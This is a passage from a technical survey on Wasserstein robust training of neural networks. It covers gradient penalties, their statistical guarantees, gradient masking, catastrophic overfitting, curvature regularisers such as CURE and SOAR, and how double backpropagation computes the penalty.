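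With d = 10 and α = 1, the required radius shrinks slightly faster than 1/√n, but the gap shrinks only like n^(−1/23), which is still 0.55 at a million examples. The rate is of little use for image classifiers, where d is in the hundreds or thousands. The proof also relies on the Lipschitz constant rather than the more accurate gradient penalty for the network class. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with controlled second derivatives might achieve better rates, but leave this open because little is known about how well such networks approximate functions.

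### A radius that shrinks with the sample

The statistical guarantee of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn requires a Wasserstein ball that contains the true distribution. With n samples in d > 2 dimensions, the ball's radius shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as much data. That is 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions and about 10²³⁶ times as much for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

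Gao shows that the ball need not contain the true distribution. It is enough for the worst-case loss to exceed the true expected loss, apart from a small remainder, and a radius of order 1/√n achieves this. The main assumption is a transport-information inequality, which says that for some constant τ and every distribution Q,

W_p(Q, P) ≤ √( τ × KL(Q, P) ),

where P is the true distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

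The inequality helps because a sample can understate the true loss by ε only if it resembles some distribution Q with an expected loss lower by ε. The probability of that falls roughly like exp(−n × KL(Q, P)). For small ε, such a Q must lie at least about ε/G away from P, so the inequality makes KL(Q, P) at least about ε²/(τG²). At order 2 the result for a single fixed model is that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

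true loss ≤ training loss + √(τt/n) × G + Lτt/n,

where G is taken over the true distribution. The number of input dimensions does not appear explicitly. For Gaussian data with standard deviation σ in every direction, τ = 2σ². With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the radius √(τt/n) is then about 0.024σ, in ten dimensions or ten thousand.

The weights of a trained model depend on the data, so the bound must hold for all candidate weights at once. Gao's simpler version of such a bound multiplies the radius by roughly √(k log n) for k weights. With a million weights confined to a set of diameter 1 and 50,000 examples, the radius is about 15√τ, which is larger than the spread of typical data. A sharper version depends on how well the losses with small gradients can fit random noise. Gao applies it to gradient-regularised neural networks and obtains a radius of order 1/√n with a remainder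 of order 1/n.

There are also conditions on the gradients. One of the order-2 results requires n > 8s²t, where s² is the largest value, over all candidate weights, of the mean fourth power of the gradient norm divided by G⁴. If a fraction f of the inputs accounts for nearly all of the squared gradient, s² is about 1/f. At 95% confidence, the sample must then be large enough to contain about 24 of these inputs on average. This is reasonable, because G cannot be estimated from a sample without them.

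The transport-information inequality fails under the usual classification rule that labels cannot move. A distribution with slightly different class proportions has a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one but an infinite Wasserstein distance. Suppose a model's loss is 0 on every cat image and 1 on every dog image. Its input gradient is zero, so robustness adds nothing to the training loss. If half of all images show dogs, the true loss is 0.5, but a sample with 45% dogs gives a training loss of only 0.45. A guarantee for fixed labels would have to account for class proportions separately.

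If ρ = a/√n for a constant a, the gradient penalty is aG/√n and its error is at most La²/(2n). For a fixed model with positive G and finite L, the error relative to the penalty therefore tends to zero as the sample grows. Gao and colleagues prove that this limit holds even if the radius depends on the data, as it does when the trainer chooses it by cross-validation, provided the radius tends to zero.

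### Whether the shrinking radius lowers the true loss

An upper bound on the true loss is a certificate, but it does not show that the robust model has a lower true loss than the ordinary one. Lam and Wang (2026), in *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the two by excess risk, which is the true expected loss of the fitted model minus the lowest achievable one. For ordinary training on n examples under standard conditions, the average excess risk is about C/n, where C is a constant. They call a reduction in C a first-order improvement, and they prove that no method in a broad class, including Wasserstein robustness, can achieve one with a radius that shrinks to zero. Any gain is then at most of order 1/n².

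The regression example shows why, and also shows that the usual radius can do harm. Let the true coefficient be 2, with noise of variance 1 and inputs of mean square 1. Ordinary least squares has an average excess risk of about 1/n. The penalty ρG moves the coefficient towards zero by about ρ, which adds about ρ² to the excess risk. With ρ = a/√n the total is about (1 + a²)/n, so a = 1 doubles it. At the radius used for the certificate in the Gaussian example above, a² = 6 and the excess risk is about seven times that of ordinary least squares. Both excess risks vanish as n grows, so the increase is small in absolute terms when n is large.

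A first-order gain requires a radius that does not shrink and a robust problem that would have the same solution as the ordinary one if data were unlimited. It also requires a condition on how the perturbation correlates with the sampling error. For the gradient penalty, having the same solution means that the best weights must also be a stationary point of G. In linear regression with fixed labels, a non-zero true coefficient never satisfies this, because a smaller coefficient always lowers the penalty.

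Lam and Wang work out a regression example for balls that reweight the data by χ² divergence. If the ball size is well chosen, and optimising for the best case instead of the worst is allowed, least squares improves to first order under Laplace noise but not under normal noise. The reverse is true for least absolute deviations. Neither method improves under skewed noise from a shifted exponential distribution. Whether robustness helps on data from the same source therefore depends on properties of the noise that a trainer seldom knows.

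The theorem assumes that only one set of weights minimizes the expected loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it, and that the number of weights stays fixed as the sample grows. Large networks that can fit their data in many different ways violate these assumptions. A penalty can matter for these networks by influencing which fit training selects, and the no-free-lunch result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit.

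Liu and colleagues report experiments closer to that situation. They trained a network with about 1,000 weights on 1,000 simulated examples and chose the radius by cross-validation. With no shift between training and test data, robust training reduced the prediction error under squared loss from 1.088 to 0.973. In a classification version, it raised accuracy from 77.2% to 86.8%. The ordinary classifier looks like a weak baseline, though, because its accuracy on clean test data rose to 81.3% when Liu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the training data with examples with reversed labels. On 3,000 MNIST images, some of them corrupted and relabelled, robust training raised accuracy on clean test images by 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points. On corrupted test images, the change ranged from −0.3 to 1.2 points.

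The no-free-lunch result also assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. For test data from another distribution within the ball, Liu and colleagues bound the excess risk by the excess worst-case risk plus 4ρ times the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Such a shift is a better reason to use a Wasserstein ball than sampling error alone, but the radius must then match the expected shift, which need not shrink as the sample grows.

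### A radius set by an attacker

In security, the attacker's abilities determine the radius. An attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can still do so after the defender collects ten times as much data. Because the radius does not shrink as the dataset grows, no limit theorem applies, and the accuracy of the penalty depends on Lρ/G for the network.

Training tends to make this ratio worse. Because G² ≤ 2L × (average loss), G must become small as a smooth network fits its data, unless L grows. The rule Lρ ≤ 0.2G can therefore hold only for radii up to 0.2 × √(2 × average loss / L). If the average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and L stays the same, this limit falls by a factor of ten.

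The logistic classifier with score 2x, evaluated at a correctly labelled example x = 5, shows how much the order p matters. The smoothness constant L is 1, so at ρ = 0.1, Lρ is about 1,100 times G and the rule fails badly. The penalty of 0.000009 is still close to the true rise in loss of 0.000010 under a pointwise attack. With the same budget, an order-2 adversary can instead move a ten-thousandth of the mass, or one example in a training set of 10,000 such examples, by 10 to x = −5, where the loss is 10. This raises the average loss by 0.001, about 110 times the penalty.

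## Where the approximation fails in trained networks

The gradient penalty depends only on the slope of the loss at the training inputs. Once a network fits its data closely, those slopes are small, Lρ is no longer small compared with G, and the slopes may be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. Training can also make the approximation errors worse, because it favours networks for which the penalty is too low.

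### Vanishing gradients and gradient masking

Suppose a one-dimensional classifier has score kx, with k > 0, and is trained with loss log(1 + exp(−kx)) on a single input at x = 1. Its answer is correct whenever x is positive, so an attacker has to move the input by 1 to change it, whatever the value of k. Making k large increases the classifier's confidence and flattens the loss at the training input, where the gradient has magnitude k/(1 + eᵏ).

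The table gives the rise in loss when a pointwise attack moves the input by 1.5.

| k | Gradient at x = 1 | Linear estimate of rise | Quadratic estimate | True rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 5.01 |

An order-2 adversary with the same radius does slightly better at k = 10. It moves 56% of the mass by 2 and raises the average loss by about 5.6.

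Adding a second-order term still leaves a large error, because the Hessian vanishes along with the gradient. At k = 10, the decision boundary is at distance 1 from the training input, but the linear expansion puts it about 1,500 away and the quadratic expansion puts it about 17 away.

An attacker who follows the gradient runs into the same problem, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and broke seven with attacks designed to get around unusable gradients. Some of those defences produced such gradients by design, for instance by including steps that have no derivative. In the logistic example, high confidence alone causes the problem.

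High confidence can even make the computed gradient exactly zero. In single precision, a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 rounds to 1, which happens in the example once k exceeds about 17. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in two networks trained on images of votes and attributes them to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

Attacks usually avoid this problem by using a loss that doesn't depend on the network's confidence. The difference-of-logits ratio divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant leaves it unchanged. A modified version of this loss restored the gradients in the ballot networks.

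*Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) penalises the gradient of the score gap instead of the gradient of the loss. In the example, the gap is kx and its gradient is k, so this penalty grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The gap divided by its gradient gives the exact distance to the boundary, which is 1 for every k.

### Zero gradient with positive curvature

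The penalty is zero wherever the input gradient of the loss is zero, but moving the input a distance ρ in a direction with upward curvature h still adds ½hρ² to the loss. This happens at every training example when a regression model fits its data perfectly.

*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) describes how ordinary training can leave such curvature behind. In its example, a linear model has d inputs, but only the first is ever nonzero in the data. Gradient descent fits the first weight, which brings the loss to zero, and leaves the others at their random initial values wⱼ. An attacker can then raise the loss by ½ε²(Σ|wⱼ|)² by shifting each unused input by ε. This rise averages about ε²d²σ²/π if the initial weights have variance σ². With 3,072 inputs (as in a CIFAR-10 image), σ² = 1/3,072 and ε = 8/255, it is about 0.96. If the useful input has mean square 1, that is nearly twice the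 loss of a model that always predicts zero.

A gradient penalty would help here only until the model fits the training data perfectly. The input gradient is the residual times the weights, so the penalty shrinks the unused weights only while the residual is nonzero.

Leaving out the gradient and keeping the curvature is unsafe too. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) examines a published robustness certificate that does this for changes to a network's features, the inputs to its last layer. For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the certificate declares all changes of length up to 0.0299 safe. A change of length 0.01 raises the loss by 0.00232, about 23 times the tolerance. The corrected safe radius for tolerance a uses both terms:

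2a / ( ‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²a/2) ),

where g is the gradient with respect to the features and D measures how far apart the weight vectors of two classes can be. At zero gradient this gives 2√(2a)/D, which is finite, as it should be. The formula is a true guarantee because the curvature of cross-entropy with respect to the features is at most D²/4 everywhere. No such simple constant is available for the inputs of a deep network.

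### Uneven moves

In the earlier example with 99 gradients of norm 0.1 and one of norm 10, the order-2 adversary moves the steep input by about 10ρ. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and the loss at that input has curvature 20 along its gradient. A pointwise attack moves the input by 0.1, which raises its loss by 1 from the slope and 0.1 from the curvature. The order-2 adversary moves it by 0.995, which raises its loss by 9.95 from the slope and 9.9 from the curvature. The linear estimate therefore misses about 9% of the rise under the pointwise attack and about half under the order-2 adversary.

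Curvature κᵢ along the gradient of input i adds a fraction εκᵢ/(2‖gᵢ‖) to the linear rise in loss under a pointwise attack, and ρκᵢ/(2G) under an order-2 Wasserstein attack. A large gradient at input i therefore reduces the relative effect of curvature in the pointwise case, but not at order 2, where the fraction depends on the average gradient size G instead of ‖gᵢ‖.

With cross-entropy, the loss is often steepest at inputs that the network already misclassifies. The loss tends to be nearly linear there, so its estimate may be good, but raising the loss further does not reduce the network's accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that, for this reason, neither cross-entropy nor the difference-of-logits ratio works well as the target of an order-2 attack. They set the loss to zero on misclassified images so that the attack uses its whole budget on images the network still classifies correctly.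 A trainer who mainly wants to prevent large changes to individual inputs can use a higher order p.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

The class scores of a ReLU network are linear between kinks, so derivatives at a training input contain no information about a kink, however close it is. In the previous section's example, the loss is flat near the input and starts to rise with slope 1 at a distance of 0.001, so all its derivatives at the input are zero.

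Ma and colleagues point out that an input almost never lies exactly on a kink, so the derivatives exist. That is true, but the damage comes from kinks near the input. Their second point is more useful: in practice they never compute the exact Hessian and compare gradients at two points instead. For a unit vector z and a step h,

Hz ≈ ( g(x + hz) − g(x) ) / h.

In the example, a step of 0.1 changes the gradient from 0 to 1, so the estimated curvature is 10. The step has to be long enough to reach the kinks that an attacker could reach.

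The alternative is to remove the kinks. The softplus unit, (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx)), is a smooth version of ReLU that approaches it as α grows. Its second derivative peaks at α/4. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports that replacing ReLU with softplus at α = 1 raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network under the paper's strongest attack from 46.89% to 49.79%. The change made almost no difference (50.84% and 50.53%) for TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and perturbed images.

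Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the largest second derivative of the activations across three adversarial training methods and two datasets. Robust accuracy was highest when this value was between 4 and 10 (α between 16 and 40 for softplus), so the smoothest activations were not the most robust. They ran each setting only once, so the exact range is uncertain. They attribute the decline above 10 to sharper curvature with respect to the weights, not the inputs, so the result can guide the choice of activations but does not test the expansion. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) had already linked low-curvature activations to less loss of robustness late in training.

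### Selection by training

The approximation can be accurate for most networks and still be poor for the one that training produces. In the logistic example with ρ = 1.5, the ordinary loss and the gradient both shrink towards zero once k exceeds about 1.3, so the penalised objective is lowest for very large k. However, the true worst-case loss under a pointwise attack is log(1 + exp(k/2)) for positive k, which grows with k. The best choice is therefore k = 0, where the classifier ignores its input.

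Even at a small radius ρ, the penalised objective can favour a loss with a larger worst-case rise. Suppose the training input is 0 and the trainer can choose between the loss 1 + x and any loss of the form 2 − cos(kx). All of them equal 1 at the training input. The first has penalty ρ and the others have penalty zero, so the penalised objective is lower for the cosines. For any fixed k, the true rise of the cosine is about k²ρ²/2 at small radii, which is negligible beside ρ and consistent with the limit theorem. But at every radius, the cosine with k = π/ρ has a true rise of 2.

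Write W(θ) for the true worst-case loss, and e(θ) for the amount by which the approximation understates it. If θ̂ minimises the approximate objective and θ* minimises the true one, then

W(θ̂) − W(θ*) ≤ e(θ̂) − e(θ*).

A theorem about fixed weights does not bound e(θ̂), because the weights θ̂ change with the radius. The uniform bound of García Trillos and García Trillos does cover e(θ̂), but it requires bounded second derivatives. This excludes the cosines, whose curvature k² is unbounded as k grows.

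Training against an upper bound on the worst case also works, because an upper bound that holds at every set of weights also holds at the ones that training selects. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) provides part of such a bound. It bounds a network's curvature over the whole input space from the properties of its layers, and proposes the curvature bound as a training penalty. If every layer has Lipschitz constant at most 1, this bound is the sum of the layers' own curvature bounds. Global bounds may be far above the curvature near the data, in which case the penalty restricts the network more than is needed to resist attacks.

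Ma and colleagues saw the selection effect in an experiment with SOAR, a penalty built from the gradient and the Hessian. They trained the same small network on CIFAR-10, computing these derivatives at three points, and attacked it at radius 8/255. The transferred attacks come from a separate, ordinarily trained network.

| Where SOAR takes the derivatives | Accuracy, unaltered images | Direct gradient attack | Transferred attack |
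|---|---|---|---|
| At the training input | 91.73% | 89.24% | 2.86% |
| At a random nearby point | 91.70% | 90.82% | 9.16% |
| At the end of a one-step attack | 87.95% | 56.06% | 79.25% |

A direct attack uses the network's own gradients, so it should do more damage than an attack transferred from another network. In the first two rows it does far less, a clear sign of gradient masking. When SOAR took its derivatives at the training input, average confidence on test images rose to 99.99%, compared with 98.11% after ordinary training and 70.33% after adversarial training. On average, only 1,043 of the input gradient's 3,072 entries were non-zero. The penalty was small because the network was saturated, as in the logistic example with large k.

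### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training depends on the same linear estimate. It shifts each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel, then trains on the shifted image. To first order, the average loss on the shifted images is the ordinary loss plus the gradient penalty for p = ∞.

The linear estimate can suddenly become inaccurate partway through training. The network still resists the one-step attack, but its accuracy under attacks with several steps drops to nearly zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) found in its experiments that this failure depends strongly on the radius. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, CIFAR-10 networks trained with the one-step attack had 74.72% accuracy at radius 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255.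 At 8/255 their accuracy was 0.00%, although they still classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly.

Qin and colleagues found that accuracy under attack depends strongly on the number of attack steps used in training. Training with one or two steps gave 0.0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while four steps gave 45.91% and sixteen gave 46.14%. They also measured the largest error of the linear expansion within the allowed radius, which was of order 10 after training with one or two steps and of order 0.1 with four or more.

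The loss surface of a collapsed network can curve even along the direction of the training attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a network with one-step attacks of different lengths. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. Training had lowered the loss near the points the attack reached, but left it high between those points and the original inputs.

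In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a collapse in which accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and ten-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness. Ordinary weight updates therefore do almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust weights.

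Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than a threshold. Combined with a penalty on differences between the network's scores for the original and shifted images, the reset gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with no collapse in four runs. It does not fix plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too. Detecting the drop also requires a multi-step attack, so the linear estimate still can't be trusted on its own.

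### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, noticed that fine-tuning a network on adversarial examples greatly reduces the eigenvalues of its input Hessian. To find out whether low curvature is a cause of robustness or a by-product, they penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE, adds the penalty

γ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖²,

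where z is the unit vector along the signs of the gradient entries and γ sets the strength. They chose this direction because the gradient tends to point where the loss curves most. The absolute cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction averaged 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it. For random directions it would be about 0.02. The curvature along the gradient, which is the curvature that the second-order expansion contains, is therefore unlikely to be negligible in these networks.

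The table shows accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, under an attack with 20 steps. CURE fine-tuned an ordinary network for 20 epochs.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

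These results suggest that low curvature accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training, though not all of it. The results do not seem to come from gradient masking, since the WideResNet's accuracy fell only to 41.1% with 100 attack steps and was 44.5% under a gradient-free attack. Qin and colleagues later attacked a published CURE network by targeting every wrong class in turn, and its accuracy was 37.57%. When they retrained with softplus units, CURE reached 45.43%, compared with 48.79% for adversarial training.

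CURE can detect kinks and vanishing gradients, but only within a distance h of the training input. In the logistic example with k = 10, the gradient is 0.00045 at the training input, 0.067 after a step of 0.5 and 5 after a step of 1, so a short step would miss most of the increase. CURE also does not penalize a steep but constant slope, so it complements the gradient penalty but does not replace it.

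Mustafa and colleagues penalise both terms. They prove that if f is the gap between the scores of two classes, an attacker who changes the answer must move the input at least

min{ R, f(x) / ( ‖∇f(x)‖ + (R/2)K ) }

for any R > 0. Here K is the largest norm of the Hessian of f within distance R of x. Their penalty, the Cross-Hölder regulariser, adds up the gradient norm and a multiple of the Hessian norm for every wrong class. About ten steps of gradient ascent find the direction in which the Hessian is largest, without ever computing the full matrix.

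The theorem is sound at every set of weights, but the training method is not, because it saves computation by replacing K with the Hessian norm at x. This replacement is accurate only if f is nearly quadratic over the distance R. For a ReLU network the Hessian norm at x would be zero, so the method needs smooth units. In preliminary tests on MNIST, the method matched a gradient-only penalty at Euclidean radii up to 4 and did better beyond that. On Fashion-MNIST, it was more robust than the gradient-only penalty but less robust than adversarial training up to radius 4.

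### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues penalise the error of the linear expansion directly. For a pointwise radius ε they define

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g·δ |,

and write δ̂ for the move that attains the maximum. The training objective is the ordinary loss plus weighted penalties on γ(ε, x) and on |g·δ̂|. In the logistic example with k = 10 and radius 1.5, γ is about 5.0, so the penalty registers the whole rise that the gradient misses. It can do this because it searches the surrounding inputs for the largest error instead of relying on derivatives at one point.

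They also show that a small γ limits the gradient. If the network's scores are close to linear over the move, then for cross-entropy |g·δ| is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This is because cross-entropy curves in the directions in which it slopes, so a loss with very little curvature cannot be steep unless the network is confidently wrong. In their tests, γ alone was a workable penalty, but adding the gradient term gave better results on ImageNet.

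On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the method reached 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 50.53% for TRADES on the same network. The lead over TRADES is less certain, since a published TRADES network of a different shape scored 52.58% under the same attack. The result is stronger on ImageNet at 4/255, where the network correctly classified 72.7% of unaltered images and 47.0% of attacked ones, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. At 16/255, accuracy under attack was only 6.1%, slightly below the 6.3% from adversarial training.

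The clearest evidence about linearity comes from networks trained with only two search steps. Adversarial training collapsed to 0%, while training on γ alone gave 44.50%. Training for linearity can therefore work with a search that is too weak for adversarial training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

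Other groups have had trouble reproducing these results. Ma and colleagues could not reproduce the reported accuracy of CURE, even with the published code. They also could not reproduce that of local linearity regularisation, and they say Yang and colleagues had failed to do so too. But Qin and colleagues obtained better results for CURE than its inventors did. The methods may be sensitive to details such as the activation function and the learning-rate schedule.

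### SOAR under stronger attacks

SOAR tries to bound the worst case of the full quadratic expansion. It combines the input Hessian and gradient in one matrix,

M = [ H g ; gᵀ 1 ],

and penalises (dε² + 1)/2 times the average length of Mz, where z is a random Gaussian vector. One random vector per example is enough in practice, and a difference of two gradients replaces the Hessian.

The bound is loose in some places and slightly too low in another. It replaces the cube of allowed pixel changes with the Euclidean ball of radius ε√d that encloses it, where perturbations can do far more damage. At the end of training, an attack reached a loss of 7.0 in the cube and 20.15 in the ball. The proof also equates the mean length of Mz with its root mean square, although the mean can be about 20% smaller. More importantly, the quadratic expansion is not an upper bound on the true loss.

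To avoid gradient masking, SOAR first takes a one-step attack of size ε/2 and expands the loss around the new point. In the logistic example with k = 10 and radius 1.5, this step moves the input from x = 1 to x = 0.25. The quadratic expansion around x = 0.25 gives a worst-case loss of 2.6, about half the true value of 5.0, whereas the expansion around x = 1 gives 0.006.

A small network trained with SOAR kept 56.06% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 42.86% for the same network with adversarial training. Ma and colleagues then ran the separate parts of AutoAttack. Each cell below gives the accuracy under an attack on cross-entropy, followed by the accuracy under an attack on the difference-of-logits ratio that tries specific wrong classes.

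| Attack | SOAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel, 8/255 | 53.40%, 18.25% | 41.57%, 38.99% |
| Each pixel, 4/255 | 63.87%, 52.64% | 61.95%, 60.11% |
| Euclidean distance 1.74 | 51.37%, 0.97% | 24.61%, 22.00% |

Changing the target of the attack lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than three percentage points in each row. At the two larger radii, it removes most of the SOAR network's accuracy. At 8/255, SOAR also falls below the first-order version of its penalty, which scored 27.56%. Adding curvature therefore improved the network's measured accuracy under one attack but reduced it under a stronger one.

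Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR may overfit to attacks on cross-entropy, rely partly on gradient masking, and use an expansion that is too inaccurate at the larger radius. They argue that masking cannot be the whole explanation, because the network kept 35.94% accuracy under a gradient-free attack at 8/255. This result does show some real robustness, but the network trails adversarial training even at 4/255, where the expansion should be more accurate.

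### Curvature in recent work

By 2026, work on fast adversarial training was using local linearity mainly to monitor and adjust the attack. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradient at the start of a one-step attack with the gradient at its end. Training already computes both, apart from one extra layer of backpropagation, so the comparison costs almost nothing. For a step of length α in direction v, one minus their cosine is approximately

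(α²/2) × ‖part of Hv perpendicular to g‖² / ‖g‖².

This is a local analogue of the squared ratio (Lρ/G)², measured along a single direction. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step and multi-step attacks visibly separated. Teymourian and colleagues report that their training method, SORA, which shortens its attack steps when the slope along the attack direction decreases, consistently prevents collapse.

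The cosine measures changes in the gradient's direction but not in its length. In the one-dimensional logistic example, it equals 1 at every distance, even though the slope grows from 0.00045 to nearly 10. A high cosine is therefore weak evidence that the gradient penalty is accurate. Comparing the lengths of the two gradients as well would cover this case.

Recent tests of explicit curvature penalties are mostly small or measure something other than accuracy under attack. Poschl (2025), in *The Curvature Rate λ*, penalises the growth of higher-order input derivatives. On a two-dimensional toy problem and MNIST, this gave about the same accuracy as sharpness-aware minimisation and a flatter loss in input space. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) studies whether explanations of a network's decisions stay stable when the input changes. On one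 of its measures, the two best methods were an explicit curvature penalty and a method that reduces curvature indirectly through the choice of learning rates. The second method required much less computation.

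## Computing the penalty, and searching for the worst case instead

We can add the gradient penalty to the loss, or search for the worst perturbation of each input and train on the perturbed inputs. The penalty requires second derivatives, while the search uses only first derivatives but needs many more of them.

### Double backpropagation

With a squared penalty of coefficient c, one weight update has five steps:

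1. Run the network forward on a minibatch and compute the loss of each example.
2. Carry derivatives back to the inputs, which gives gᵢ for each example, and keep the record of this computation.
3. Add c times the mean of ‖gᵢ‖² to the mean loss.
4. Differentiate the total with respect to the weights. This second backward pass goes back through step 2 as well as step 1.
5. Change the weights.

Drucker and LeCun introduced this procedure, double backpropagation, in the early 1990s to improve generalisation. Etmann (2019) notes in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that Drucker and LeCun's 1992 formulas cover only networks with one hidden layer. Automatic differentiation now handles other architectures without hand-derived formulas.

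The fourth step computes

∇_θ ‖g‖² = 2Mg,

where M is the matrix of mixed second derivatives of the loss, with a row for each weight and a column for each input coordinate. For ten million weights and a CIFAR-10 image, M would have about 30 billion entries. The update needs only the product Mg, which is the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the input moves along g, and backpropagation computes this product without building M. The input Hessian H does not appear at all. It describes how g changes with the input, whereas the update depends on how g changes with the weights.

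In the one-weight model from the first section, with prediction wx, w = 3, x = 1 and y = 2, the input gradient g is 6 and the mixed derivative is 4wx − 2y = 8. The weight gradient of g² is therefore 2 × 8 × 6 = 96. At λ = 40 the penalty coefficient is 1/160, so the penalty adds 96/160 = 0.6 to the weight gradient, raising it from 2 to 2.6.

A common mistake in step 2 is to differentiate the batch's mean loss instead of its summed loss. This divides every gᵢ by the batch size, so with 128 examples the penalty is 16,384 times too small. Batch normalisation causes a subtler error, because it makes each example's loss depend on the other inputs in the batch.

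### What the penalty cannot pass on to a ReLU network

The input gradient of a ReLU network's output depends on which units are on. A small enough change in the weights doesn't change which units are on, so the second backward pass treats this pattern as fixed. The biases affect the input gradient only through this pattern, so a penalty on the input gradient of the output has zero gradient with respect to the biases.

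At x = 1, a ReLU unit with input weight 2 and bias −1.9 has a pre-activation of 0.1, so it is on and its slope with respect to x is 2. Lowering the bias by slightly more than 0.1 would switch the unit off and remove the slope, but the derivative of the slope with respect to the bias is zero. For a softplus unit with the same weight and bias and α = 10, the slope is 1.46 and its derivative with respect to the bias is 3.9, so training can lower the slope by lowering the bias.

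A penalty on the gradient of the loss does affect the biases of a ReLU network, but in a less useful way. For cross-entropy, g is the derivative of the class scores with respect to the input, multiplied by the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. The biases can lower the penalty only by shrinking that gap, which on a correctly classified example means making the network more confident. This is the saturation described in the previous section, which left the gradients tiny and the network vulnerable. With smooth units, the biases can also reduce the slope of the scores.

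The penalised objective also jumps whenever a weight change moves a kink across a training input. Etmann argues that this matters little in practice because training averages over batches. In a batch of 128, one crossing changes the objective by only 1/128 of that example's jump. Averaging addresses the instability but does not supply the missing derivative.

### Comparing two losses instead

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, replace double backpropagation with a finite difference. With d = g/‖g‖, the unit vector along the input gradient,

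‖g‖² ≈ ( [ℓ(θ; x + hd, y) − ℓ(θ; x, y)] / h )².

One backward pass gives d. The trainer then holds d constant and differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights by ordinary backpropagation. Holding d constant introduces no error to leading order, because d is the direction of steepest rise and turning it slightly does not change the slope to first order.

Finlay and Oberman use a step of h = 0.01. In the one-weight example this gives a slope of 6.09 instead of 6, an excess of h/2 times the curvature of 18. They regard this error as useful, because lowering the estimate also discourages upward curvature. However, it does so only within a distance h of the input. A change of 8/255 in every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has Euclidean length 1.74, so a step of 0.01 would miss most of the kinks an attacker could reach.

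When distance is measured by the largest change in any pixel, they set d to the signs of the gradient entries divided by √N, where N is the number of input coordinates. The slope along this d is ‖g‖₁/√N, so the formula returns ‖g‖₁²/N. A coefficient derived from a radius must therefore be multiplied by N, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

### Minibatches and the square root

The squared penalty is an average over examples, so a random minibatch gives unbiased estimates of the penalty and its gradient. The root-mean-square penalty ρG takes a square root after averaging, so minibatch estimates of G are too low on average, and the penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is also biased.

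The table uses the earlier set of 100 inputs, 99 with gradient norm 0.1 and one with norm 10.

| Batch size | Average minibatch value of G |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.406 |
| 50 | 0.759 |
| 100 (all the data) | 1.005 |

With one example per batch, the penalty is ρ times the mean gradient norm, which is the penalty for a pointwise attack. Small batches in effect give the adversary a separate budget for each batch, so it cannot move the examples in one batch less in order to move those in another more. García Trillos and García Trillos advise against small batches for this reason, except at p = ∞, where the penalty is already a mean. A less demanding remedy is to use the squared penalty and reset its coefficient to ρ/(2G) as training proceeds, estimating G from a running average of G² over many batches.

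### From a radius to a coefficient

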